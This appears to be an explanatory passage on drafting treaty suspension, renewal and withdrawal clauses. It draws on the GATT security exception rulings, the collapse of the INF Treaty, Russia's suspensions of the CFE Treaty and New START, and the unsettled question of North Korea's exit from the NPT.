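Court review is also slow. The European Court ruled on the British scheme seven years after the first detentions and four years after Parliament abandoned it. In 2023 it held in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* that Turkish courts had breached a core right, the ban on retroactive punishment, by convicting a teacher largely for using a messaging app. By then thousands of similar cases were waiting. Former detainees can still receive compensation after a late ruling, but a ruling seven years after Arland broke its missile cap would come too late for its neighbours to use.

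### Reviewing a clause that looks self-judging

Arland may object that its clause leaves the decision to Arland alone. Trade lawyers have argued over such a clause since 1947. Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

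For decades governments mostly avoided asking for a ruling on these words. Then Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Russia was blocking its lorries and trains from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel hearing the dispute had no power to examine the matter further. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed with Russia on this point.

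The panel disagreed in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). It read "which it considers" as applying to whether an action is necessary, but not to whether a war or emergency exists. Otherwise the list of circumstances would be pointless, since a member could always declare that one of them was present. The panel therefore asked three questions:

- Was there, as a matter of fact, a war or an emergency in international relations, such as armed conflict or a serious crisis between states?
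- Had Russia said clearly enough what essential security interest it was protecting?
- Was it at least plausible that the restrictions protected that interest?

Russia won on all three points. Relations with Ukraine had collapsed in 2014, other countries had imposed sanctions over the conflict, and restricting transit near the border was not an implausible response. The panel added that a government must explain its interests in more detail the further its situation is from armed conflict. The panel did review Russia's measures, but leniently, so Russia had little to object to beyond the review itself.

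A year later Saudi Arabia failed part of the same test under an almost identical clause in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. A panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar was an emergency. But Saudi Arabia had also declined to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying a Qatari company's sports channels, and the panel saw no plausible connection between that decision and Saudi security.

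In December 2022, the panels ruled against a more powerful government, the United States. In 2018 it had put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that imports weakened industries its armed forces relied on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. The panels accepted that the world was producing too much steel, but they did not find an emergency in international relations comparable in gravity to war.

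The US trade representative's office rejected the rulings the same day. It said the United States would not remove the tariffs and had held for over 70 years that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. The rulings therefore never became binding. In June 2025 the United States raised both tariffs to 50 per cent.

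The 1947 negotiating record and the clause's grammar fit the panels' reading better than the American one. An American delegate explained during the negotiations that the clause had to leave room for real security measures without letting countries disguise commercial ones. The American reading still has some support. A government at risk will not want foreign trade lawyers to decide whether it is safe, and in a 1949 dispute over American export controls, GATT members heard the argument that each country must be the final judge of its own security. The panels' legal argument was good, but it did not get the tariffs removed.

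Article XXI is easier to review than a supreme-interests clause, in which "if it decides" comes before every condition. A drafter can use the same approach by attaching the self-judging words only to the question the state must answer alone. Arland's clause, for example, might let it build "the number of missiles it considers necessary" while any state within range has more than 300. Arland would judge how many it needed, but inspectors or satellite images could show whether any state within range, such as Borovia, had more than 300, and Arland's right to build would end once none did.

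### Expiry dates and renewal votes

The most common way to limit an emergency is an expiry date, which means a government has to act to keep its powers. The evidence that this works is modest. Peru's constitution limits an emergency to 60 days but allows renewal, and Peru filed an average of 16.5 derogations a year from 1983 to 1992. Turkey's parliament never refused a renewal, and neither has Ukraine's. The most encouraging evidence is that states that derogated during Covid-19 had a better record on time limits than states that didn't, but this may only be because governments that already meant to end their emergencies were more likely to derogate.

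An emergency becomes harder to renew if each vote needs a larger majority than the last. Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), with thresholds that rise to 60, 70 and then 80 per cent. South Africa's 1996 constitution has a milder version, in which an emergency lasts 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly may extend it once for up to three months, and each later extension needs 60 per cent.

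Suppose the nine partners of Arland, an invented state, vote on each renewal of its suspension. Each partner votes independently, with a 90 per cent chance of voting yes if the danger is real and a 60 per cent chance if it is doubtful. The number of votes required rises from five to eight.

| Renewal | Votes needed out of 9 | Chance that a justified suspension is still in force | Chance that a doubtful one is |
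|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 2 | 6 | 99% | 35% |
| 3 | 7 | 94% | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | 73% | 0.6% |

If every renewal needed only five votes, a doubtful suspension would have a 29 per cent chance of surviving all four. The rising threshold nearly eliminates that chance, but it also ends more than a quarter of justified suspensions, mostly at the last step. Stopping the rise at seven votes would be better, because 89 per cent of justified suspensions would then survive four renewals, and only 2 per cent of doubtful ones would. Real votes would not match these figures exactly, because allies vote together and a neighbour within range of Arland's new missiles might vote no however grave the danger from Borovia.

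Another risk is that a threshold counted against all seats could end an emergency that most members want to extend. In July 2026, 313 members of Ukraine's parliament voted to extend martial law and two voted against, according to *Rada approved extension of martial law and mobilization until October 31* (2026). In October, 293 voted to extend it, according to Fakti.bg's *Zelensky extends martial law and mobilization until January* (2026). The parliament has 450 seats, many of them vacant, so the votes in favour were 70 and 65 per cent of all seats. Both would fall short of Ackerman's final threshold if it applied to all seats, and Ukraine would have lost its emergency powers during an invasion that almost no member thought was over. A treaty should measure the threshold against the votes that parties cast and set a minimum attendance.

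No government has yet tested the South African rule. When Covid-19 arrived, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law that let a minister renew it every month without a vote in parliament. It lasted more than two years. Ministers may have avoided declaring a state of emergency because the procedure was demanding, or they may have found the other law more convenient. In either case, a strict emergency clause does little good if a government can use a looser one to respond to the same events.

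### Fixed maximums and rising costs

The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* (1994), which added rules to the GATT clause on emergency tariffs, has the most complete set of time limits. An emergency tariff, called a safeguard, may initially last up to four years. The government can extend it only if a new investigation shows that the industry still needs protection and is adjusting, and the total may not exceed eight years, or ten for a developing country. If a safeguard is to last more than a year, the government must relax it at regular intervals. After it ends, the government generally may not impose another on the same product for as long as the first lasted, or for two years if that is longer.

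The agreement also delays retaliation in some cases. A country that offers no acceptable compensation still faces retaliation, as under the GATT clause, but its partners must wait three years if imports actually rose and the safeguard follows the rules. After that, the country risks retaliation if it keeps the safeguard in place, and a good escape clause requires some such penalty for prolonging an emergency.

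The American steel tariffs of 2002 are the best evidence for combining review with retaliation. President George W. Bush imposed them in March 2002 as a safeguard meant to last three years. In November 2003 the Appellate Body upheld a ruling that they broke the agreement, which freed other members to retaliate at once. The European Union had prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush removed the tariffs in December, saying they had achieved their purpose.

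In 2018 the United States protected the same industry under the security exception, which has no time limit, requires no compensation and, in the US view, cannot be reviewed by a judge. By the time the United States doubled the steel tariff in 2025, the 2018 tariffs had already lasted more than four times as long as the earlier protection. Other things had changed too, above all the American attitude to the WTO, which by then had no working appeal body. But the comparison suggests that a drafter should look for every clause a government could use instead of the strict one, and apply the same maximum duration to all of them.

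An arms treaty could adopt most of the safeguards rules with little change. Arland's suspension might last a year, with at most two renewals, each requiring new evidence and a larger vote. Its neighbours could refrain from matching the new missiles during the first year and be free to match them afterwards. Arland would also have to destroy some of the extra missiles each year once Borovia began to disarm. The ban on immediate reuse matters as much as the maximum length, since without it Arland could let a three-year suspension expire and declare a new one the next day.

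## Responding to a suspected breach without ending the treaty

Arland at least declares its suspension. Suppose instead that Corvania, one of Arland's nine treaty partners, seems to be hiding 50 missiles beyond its permitted 200, and denies it. If the others ignore the signs, they may go on obeying a cap that Corvania does not, but if they drop the cap, they may destroy a working treaty over a mistake. Russia and the United States had a dispute of this kind under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the treaty ended.

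### From accusation to collapse

Under the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country visited listed bases and factories in the other. The ban had no end date, but inspections stopped in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. After that, each government had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

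The dispute centred on a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* date its first tests to 2008. The treaty allowed missiles of any range for ships and aircraft, and let both countries test them from a fixed launcher on land. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

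It took the United States years to work this out. The Obama administration first raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and formally accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied the charge and complained that it came without details. It also accused the United States of three violations of its own:

- using target rockets with banned ranges to test missile defences;
- flying armed drones, which Russia counted as cruise missiles;
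- planning to put Mk-41 launchers in Romania for missile defence, although the navy's version of the launcher can fire cruise missiles.

The United States replied that all three programmes complied with the treaty. NTI (2019), an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, dates the complaint about the launchers to 28 July 2014, so each side was accusing the other almost from the start.

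The treaty had a body for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either side asked. Neither side asked for a meeting about the 9M729 until October 2016. The commission met that November, 28 months after the formal accusation, and again in December 2017. It could discuss a complaint but had no power to decide one, and neither meeting settled the dispute. By the second meeting, Russia had reportedly begun deploying the missile. When the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but insisted that it had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range.

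President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. But on 4 December his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach and said the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to full compliance. He said the United States would not test, produce or deploy any banned missile during those 60 days.

The two governments met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty, if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused, arguing that inspecting a missile would not show how far it could fly, and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729. Russia then showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but NATO governments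 stayed away.

On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia announced its own suspension the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Two legal routes on the same day

The United States gave different legal grounds for suspending the INF Treaty and for withdrawing from it. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note in an international law journal, quotes the State Department on both. The department based the suspension on Russia's material breach and on customary law, since the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention. It based the withdrawal on the supreme-interests clause in Article XV and named Russia's continued violation as the extraordinary event.

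If the United States was wrong about the 9M729, its suspension was unlawful, because a state cannot suspend a treaty over a breach that did not happen. Its withdrawal would probably still have been valid, because Article XV left the decision to the withdrawing party. The legality of its actions therefore probably depended on being right about the missile only during the six months of suspension, from February to August. No court examined whether the United States was right, and the commission could not examine it either.

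Using both routes together also removed most of the value of the notice period. Neither side observed the treaty from the first day, so the six months served only as a last chance for Russia to change its mind. The 60-day warning in December partly made up for this, but it was a month shorter than the waiting period in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention. To keep the notice period useful, a treaty should provide that a party alleging a breach stays bound by the limits until its withdrawal takes effect, apart from any countermeasures the treaty allows.

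### Why the United States left

Russian cheating is the official explanation, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Two American administrations with very different views of arms control made the same accusation. NATO's members supported it, and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany spoke of years of Russian violations. Russia also had a motive. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia also proposed opening the treaty to every country with the missiles it banned, but no other country joined. Cheating would have let Russia have those missiles without taking the blame for ending the ban. But the United States published very little of its evidence, so outsiders have to trust its intelligence agencies.

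Although Russia made the breach worse after 2014 by deploying the missile, the breach cannot fully explain the US exit. The Obama administration knew about the same missile and stayed in the treaty, and in 2017 Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage".

China is a plausible unstated reason for the U.S. withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In October 2018 Trump complained about China's intermediate-range missiles as well as Russia's, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that the view that the treaty held the United States back, especially against China, eventually prevailed in his administration. China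 had never joined the treaty and refused to do so. Yet the formal notice the following February named only Russia. The United States could have cited China too, much as it had cited the missiles of countries outside the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it left that agreement, but European allies would have found that harder to support. They had reportedly been dismayed in October, and came to support the U.S. position after months of consultation about the Russian violation.

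Russia's foreign ministry preferred a third explanation, that Washington had long wanted to be rid of limits on its missiles. The order of events gives this some support, since Trump announced the exit six weeks before Pompeo offered Russia a way to prevent it. The United States also tested a missile from an Mk-41 launcher 16 days after the treaty ended. The Pentagon said that this was not the system installed in Romania, but the test weakened its argument that Russia's complaint was baseless. However, the White House (2019) counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings, which suggests that the United States was not just looking for an excuse to leave.

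The most likely explanation combines the first two. Russia's breach gave the United States a legal ground for withdrawing and the support of its allies, and China's missiles were a reason not to try very hard to save the treaty. If that is right, a better procedure for handling the breach might have delayed the treaty's end but not prevented it.

### A promise without inspectors

In place of the treaty, President Putin promised in 2019 that Russia would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. In December 2021 Russia proposed an agreement under which neither country would place them within reach of the other's territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The 2019 promise did not cover production, and no inspector could check it. The United States believed that Russia had already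 deployed several battalions of the 9M729 when Putin made the promise, and so was violating it from the start.

On 4 August 2025, Russia's foreign ministry announced in a statement carried by TASS that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its self-imposed moratorium, because the conditions for it had disappeared. The ministry cited American missiles heading for Europe and Asia, including a deployment planned for Germany in 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025).

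That December, satellite pictures led a team of researchers to a former airfield in Belarus, five kilometres from the Russian border. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) identifies the site as the likely base for the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry up to six nuclear warheads and probably has a range of around 3,500 kilometres with them. The INF Treaty would have banned this missile. Within days of the finding, Russia's defence ministry announced that an Oreshnik unit was on combat duty in Belarus (TRT World, *Russia deploys its newest Oreshnik missile system on combat duty in Belarus*).

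### Two treaties that Russia suspended

By then Russia had suspended two other treaties, neither of which had a suspension clause. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters from the Atlantic to the Urals. A 1999 update never took effect because NATO members would not ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 Putin, citing extraordinary circumstances, ordered a suspension that took effect that December. Russia stopped sending data and admitting inspectors, and no longer accepted the caps, though it said it had no plans for a large build-up.

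The other parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe waited almost four years to respond to Russia's suspension of the treaty. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia their data and stopped accepting Russian inspectors. They continued exchanging data and inspections with everyone else, and the United States offered to resume with Russia as soon as Russia did, but Russia never resumed. It completed a formal withdrawal in November 2023, nearly sixteen years after its suspension began, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty among themselves.

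New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 nuclear warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections were the first part of the treaty to stop. They ended in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear bases while the United States and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. His foreign ministry added that circumstances had fundamentally changed and that the United States was itself in material breach because it had wrongly removed converted launchers from the count.

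The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid and did not suspend the treaty in return. Over the following months, it withheld data on its forces, stopped reporting its missile movements and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It described these steps as proportionate and reversible. Both countries kept notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both countries said they were still keeping to the numerical limits. Nobody could check these claims. Experts put each country's deployed warheads at about 1,700. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, so this total probably isn't a violation, even though it looks like one.

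| | INF Treaty | Conventional forces treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to suspend | United States, February 2019 | Russia, December 2007 | Russia, February 2023 |
| Ground given | Russian breach | Extraordinary circumstances | Changed circumstances and an American breach |
| Inspections at that point | Over since 2001 | Working | Stopped since 2020 |
| Limits afterwards | Neither side bound | Russia no longer bound; the others still were | Both said they kept them |
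| Response | Russia suspended too | After four years, others withheld data and inspections | United States withheld data and inspections |
| End | Withdrawal after 6 months | Russian withdrawal after almost 16 years | Expiry after 3 years |

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not take him up on it and wanted a new treaty that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, found it hard to imagine any informal extension. The two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had stopped in 2021.

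Nothing had replaced the limits by mid-November 2026. In August Kommersant cited a source who said there was no dialogue at all. On 28 September Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump said in October that he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and President Xi Jinping at a summit in China the following month (An ninh Thủ đô (2026), *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO still described a treaty among all the nuclear powers as a possibility, according to RIA Novosti.

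### Weakening norms or changing interests

Three treaties have failed in similar ways, which may mean that states are losing the norm, or shared expectation, that they should limit their weapons. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) use six case studies to ask why some norms disappear while others only shrink. They argue that a norm is in danger when its challengers are stronger than its defenders. Whether it then shrinks or disappears depends on how precise it is and how stable its surroundings are. States can reinterpret a vague norm to suit new wishes, especially in stable times. If the norm is precise and its surroundings are changing, they have no room to reinterpret it, so they abolish it.

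The INF Treaty fits this well. Its ban began at exactly 500 kilometres, China and others were building the missiles it covered, and its two main parties were also its challengers. The other two treaties also fit. But all three had exact limits and all three faced a changing world, so we cannot tell from them whether a vaguer treaty would have lasted longer. A vaguer missile limit would also have been harder to verify. An exact limit needs an easy way to change the number, because states cannot quietly stretch it.

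Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms usually survive considerable violation, and that what looks like a norm's death is more often its modification or replacement. They consider compliance a poor measure of a norm's strength. Russia's moratorium could count as a modification, since it kept part of the old ban in a weaker form. It lasted six years, which shows limited resilience.

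*Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that scholars judge a norm's strength by its legal status, by compliance, or by whether states still accept it, and that they often reach competing conclusions. How strong the INF ban was also depends on the measure. According to American evidence, compliance began to fail with the tests of 2008, but the ban remained legally binding until 2019, and in December 2017 both governments were still declaring that they would work to preserve it.

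A change of interests explains the INF case more simply. Russia wanted missiles for use against its neighbours, and the United States came to want them for use against China. Neither claimed that breaking a treaty was acceptable. Russia denied that its missile had a banned range, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal before it tested a missile with such a range. Governments that no longer cared about keeping treaties would not have bothered to deny a breach or give notice.

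The evidence of erosion is stronger for a different rule, that a state may not suspend a treaty just because it wants to. Russia suspended treaties this way in 2007 and 2023, and Ukraine suspended the mine ban in 2025. Other parties objected but did little to penalize them. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Ahlström had already warned that neither country had suffered for leaving and that this might make later exits easier. Three suspensions in eighteen years are too few to establish a trend, and two of them arose from the war in Ukraine. Still, a drafter should assume that a party in a serious dispute will suspend the treaty whether or not the text mentions suspension.

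### A timetable for accusations

Three and a half years passed between the first American complaint about the 9M729 and the first meeting of the commission. A treaty can set deadlines for responding to complaints. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a party to answer a request for clarification within ten days. If the party that asked is not satisfied, it can demand a challenge inspection at any site, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. No party demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another state so publicly seemed too hostile. An automatic timetable would make such an inspection feel more routine.

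For Corvania's 50 suspected missiles, it might look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The accuser sends Corvania and the inspectors a written question naming the site and what it suspects |
| 10 | Corvania must answer |
| 20 | Inspectors visit the site |
| 45 | They report what they found, or that Corvania refused them entry |
| 60 | All ten parties meet to discuss the report |
| 90 | If the dispute is still open, parties within range may begin the countermeasures listed in the treaty |

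The accuser would have to reveal enough to let Corvania identify the missiles. Russia complained for years that it did not know which missile the Americans meant, although the State Department said in 2017 that it had supplied test coordinates and the names of the manufacturers. To protect its sources, the accuser could show the most sensitive evidence to the inspectors alone. It could also take as long as it needed to gather evidence, because the time limit would start only when it asked its question.

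Deadlines don't help if inspectors can't measure the thing in dispute. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, which nobody can determine by looking at the missile, so the American refusal in Geneva was more reasonable than it sounded. The treaty could instead have banned any ground-launched cruise missile above a certain length or fuel capacity. That rule would have caught some missiles outside the prohibited range, but inspectors could have applied it by measuring the missile.

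### Keeping the inspectors in place

Inspections matter most once an accusation exists, because intelligence alone produces many false alarms. Suppose that, before any warning, there is a 5 per cent chance that Corvania is hiding missiles. Suppose also that satellites would show suspicious signs in 90 per cent of cases where a state was cheating, and in 10 per cent of cases where it was not. Once the signs appear, the chance that Corvania is cheating is

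(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent.

About two in three such alarms would be false, since the chance that missiles are hidden is only 32 per cent. If inspectors would find hidden missiles four times out of five, and they visit and find nothing, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. If the inspectors have already left, the chance stays the same, and each government decides for itself how seriously to take the alarm.

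The INF Treaty provided for inspections to end because they were meant to check the destruction of old missiles. Longer inspections might still have missed the 9M729 missile during its tests, since inspectors could visit only listed sites. They would have had a better chance of finding it after deployment began in 2016. A permanent ban needs inspections for as long as it lasts and some right to visit unlisted sites.

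The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, without meaning to end them. Nothing restarted the inspections when the pandemic eased, and by then the two governments had little contact. A treaty should give every pause an end date, after which inspections resume unless both sides agree to extend the pause.

The treaty should also forbid parties from suspending inspections or data exchange in response to a breach. Otherwise an injured state could use Article 60 of the Vienna Convention to suspend inspections along with the rest of the treaty. Russia's objection in 2023 could still arise, because a country at war has some reason to keep out inspectors from a government that is arming its enemy. That treaty had only two parties, so no other country could send inspectors. In a treaty with ten, a country outside the quarrel could send them instead.

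### Countermeasures a state can undo

International law already allows an injured state to answer a breach with countermeasures while the treaty stays in force. It must first call on the other state to comply. Its response must be proportionate, should be reversible, and must end once the other state complies. If it turns out there was no breach, the state that responded has itself acted unlawfully.

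The United States tried a milder version under the INF Treaty. In December 2017 it began research on a conventional missile with a range the treaty banned. The treaty allowed such research as long as the United States did not produce or test the missile. It also took economic measures against the Russian organisations that had developed and built the 9M729, and promised to stop both the research and the measures if Russia returned to compliance. Ten months later Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, so the policy had little time to work.

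Partial responses did not bring Russia back under any of the three treaties, but they kept more of the treaties in effect. The conventional forces treaty continued among the other parties for twelve years after they stopped applying parts of it to Russia, and both sides said they observed New START's limits for three years after Russia's suspension, until the treaty expired. The INF Treaty, which both sides suspended in full, ended six months later. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of partial measures, because both countries still wanted New START's limits in 2023 and neither much wanted the INF ban in 2019.

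Withholding data, as the United States did in 2023, is reversible and proportionate but poorly targeted. Russia had made its forces harder to monitor, and the American response made American forces harder to monitor too, which gave Russian planners more reason to assume the worst. A treaty could give injured parties better options, such as suspending the violator's vote or denying it technology that the treaty otherwise entitles it to share.

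If inspectors confirmed Corvania's 50 extra missiles, or Corvania refused to let them look, the treaty might also let each neighbour within range build parts for up to 50 missiles of its own and store them under the inspectors' seal. The neighbours could assemble the missiles only if Corvania still had not complied after a further six months, and would have to destroy the parts once Corvania complied. If Corvania had only refused entry, the right to build parts should lapse as soon as inspectors visited and found nothing. The neighbours would then scrap any parts they had built, and the cap of 200 would remain intact.

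## Setting the duties of a state that has left

Corvania could also respond to the accusation by leaving. Suppose the treaty entitles members to share civilian rocket technology, and the other parties have sold Corvania engines for launching weather satellites. Corvania gives notice, waits out the notice period and leaves lawfully. Then it builds the engines into missiles. Its neighbours face missiles they helped to supply, and Corvania has broken no rule by using the engines this way.

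The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has the same gap. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, explain that lawyers have usually read it as letting parties without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes. Either material can be used in a power station or a bomb. A party can therefore do most of the work of building a bomb while it is a member, with foreign help, and finish after it leaves.

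### What Article 70 leaves in force

The default rule is Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. Once a withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to perform the treaty, but the withdrawal does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the treaty's performance had already created. A state that leaves therefore remains responsible for its earlier breaches. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty has a similar rule. The Philippines left the court in March 2019, yet in March 2025 police in Manila arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant for crimes allegedly committed while the country was a member.

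Under Article 70, the other parties could still hold Corvania responsible for the 50 missiles it hid while it was a member. The engines are a harder case. A supplier might argue that their sale created a "legal situation" in which Corvania may use them only peacefully, for as long as they last. But if that restriction comes only from the treaty, obeying it after withdrawal looks like further performance, from which Article 70 releases Corvania.

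Article 70 applies unless the treaty provides otherwise, so negotiators can include duties that continue after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves, but the NPT has no such provision.

### What followed North Korea's exit

In January 2003, North Korea gave the Security Council one day's warning of its withdrawal, and the Council did nothing. China blocked even an order for North Korea to keep complying while the Council considered the reasons for withdrawal, and from April China hosted talks instead. Bunn and Timerbaev report that Russia also insisted on negotiation.

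North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and follow the rules that bind NPT parties, and banned trade with it in heavy weapons and nuclear equipment. These orders bind North Korea under the UN Charter whether or not it belongs to the NPT. The Council could have issued them in 2003, before North Korea had tested anything. The Council tightened the sanctions several times up to 2017, and North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests in those years.

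Governments have not settled whether North Korea has left the NPT. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, the other parties do not accept its exit as valid under Article X. But Ford, a US assistant secretary of state until 2021, doubts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that they ever agreed on this. He recalls that officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a party, and throwing it away would have implied that it had left.

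### Inspections that end with membership

Safeguards are the inspections and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The standard agreement for NPT parties covers all the nuclear material in a country, but it lasts only while the country is a party, so a state can end these inspections by leaving. An older type of agreement, from the 1960s, covers only particular items, such as one reactor and its fuel, but it does not depend on NPT membership and continues after an exit.

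Ford wants NPT parties to agree now that permanent safeguards of the older type would take over if they ever left. This would give inspectors a legal right to stay, but a state could still keep them out, as North Korea did when it expelled its inspectors before announcing its exit. Refusing them would, however, be a new breach that the agency could report at once.

### Proposals to close the gap

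Several governments proposed repairs between 2004 and 2008:

- France wanted a withdrawing state to remain responsible for its earlier violations and to return nuclear materials, facilities and technology to the countries that had supplied them.
- Germany wanted everything a state had obtained through membership, including know-how, to stay under safeguards for ever. It also wanted to deny the right of withdrawal to a state that was violating the treaty.
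- South Korea and the United States asked all countries to stop nuclear cooperation with any state that left, and asked the Security Council to keep inspections going there.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that every notice of withdrawal should prompt an automatic review by the Council. A UN panel of former ministers and presidents wanted an immediate check on whether the departing state had complied with the treaty.

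France's point about earlier violations repeats Article 70. A duty to return supplied equipment would be new, but it would have recovered little from North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander note that Soviet help began in the 1950s, long before North Korea joined the NPT. North Korea copied the reactor that produced its plutonium from a published British design, and it probably mined most of the uranium itself. A return rule would work better against a state that had bought its reactors abroad, although it could not recover know-how.

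Pierre Goldschmidt, who had led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left, proposed the most detailed plan in January 2020. As Ford summarises it, Goldschmidt accepted that nobody could deny states the right to withdraw, but wanted the Security Council to set the consequences in advance, in a binding resolution that applied to every country. The resolution would give inspectors wider powers in any state that the IAEA found in violation. It would also put a withdrawing state's most sensitive plants under "irreversible" safeguards and forbid that state to make weapons with anything the agency had previously inspected.

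Goldschmidt also wanted the Council to declare that any notice of withdrawal is a threat to international peace, the finding it needs before it can impose sanctions. A narrower version would apply only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation. The Council has made general rules before, as in 2004, when its Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

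With such a resolution in place, the Council would not have to argue during a crisis about whether an exit was dangerous, but it would still have to vote on each penalty. In 2003, China could have vetoed sanctions, just as it blocked everything else.

Ford sees little chance that the Council will adopt the plan. He says the proposals had led only to the non-binding Resolution 1887 of 2009, which encouraged suppliers to require the return of their goods after a state withdraws and urged states to make permanent safeguards a condition of supply. He argues that Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey want to remain free to withdraw, while Russia and China tolerate nuclear proliferation that mainly troubles the United States. Many non-aligned countries dislike any new burden on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers keep theirs. Ford is not a neutral judge of Russian and Chinese motives,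 but China's conduct in 1993 and 2003 fits his account.

He therefore wants like-minded governments to act without the Council. They could pass laws that automatically impose sanctions on a violator that leaves the treaty, and write return clauses into their nuclear supply agreements. The supply agreements look more promising, because a buyer has to accept the clause before it receives anything. But they work only if all suppliers insist on the clause. Ford complains that China, France, Russia and South Korea sold nuclear technology without insisting on the IAEA's stricter inspection protocol.

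### Whether the repairs rewrite a sovereign right

Ford takes seriously the objection that states joined the NPT on terms that included an exit clause, and that it seems unfair to change those terms afterwards. He also thinks some exits might be justified. If American guarantees collapsed and Poland or Japan faced invasion, he would not tell either country to sacrifice its existence for the treaty. He adds that the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that even using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. This overstates the opinion, in which the Court said it could not conclude definitively whether such use would be lawful.

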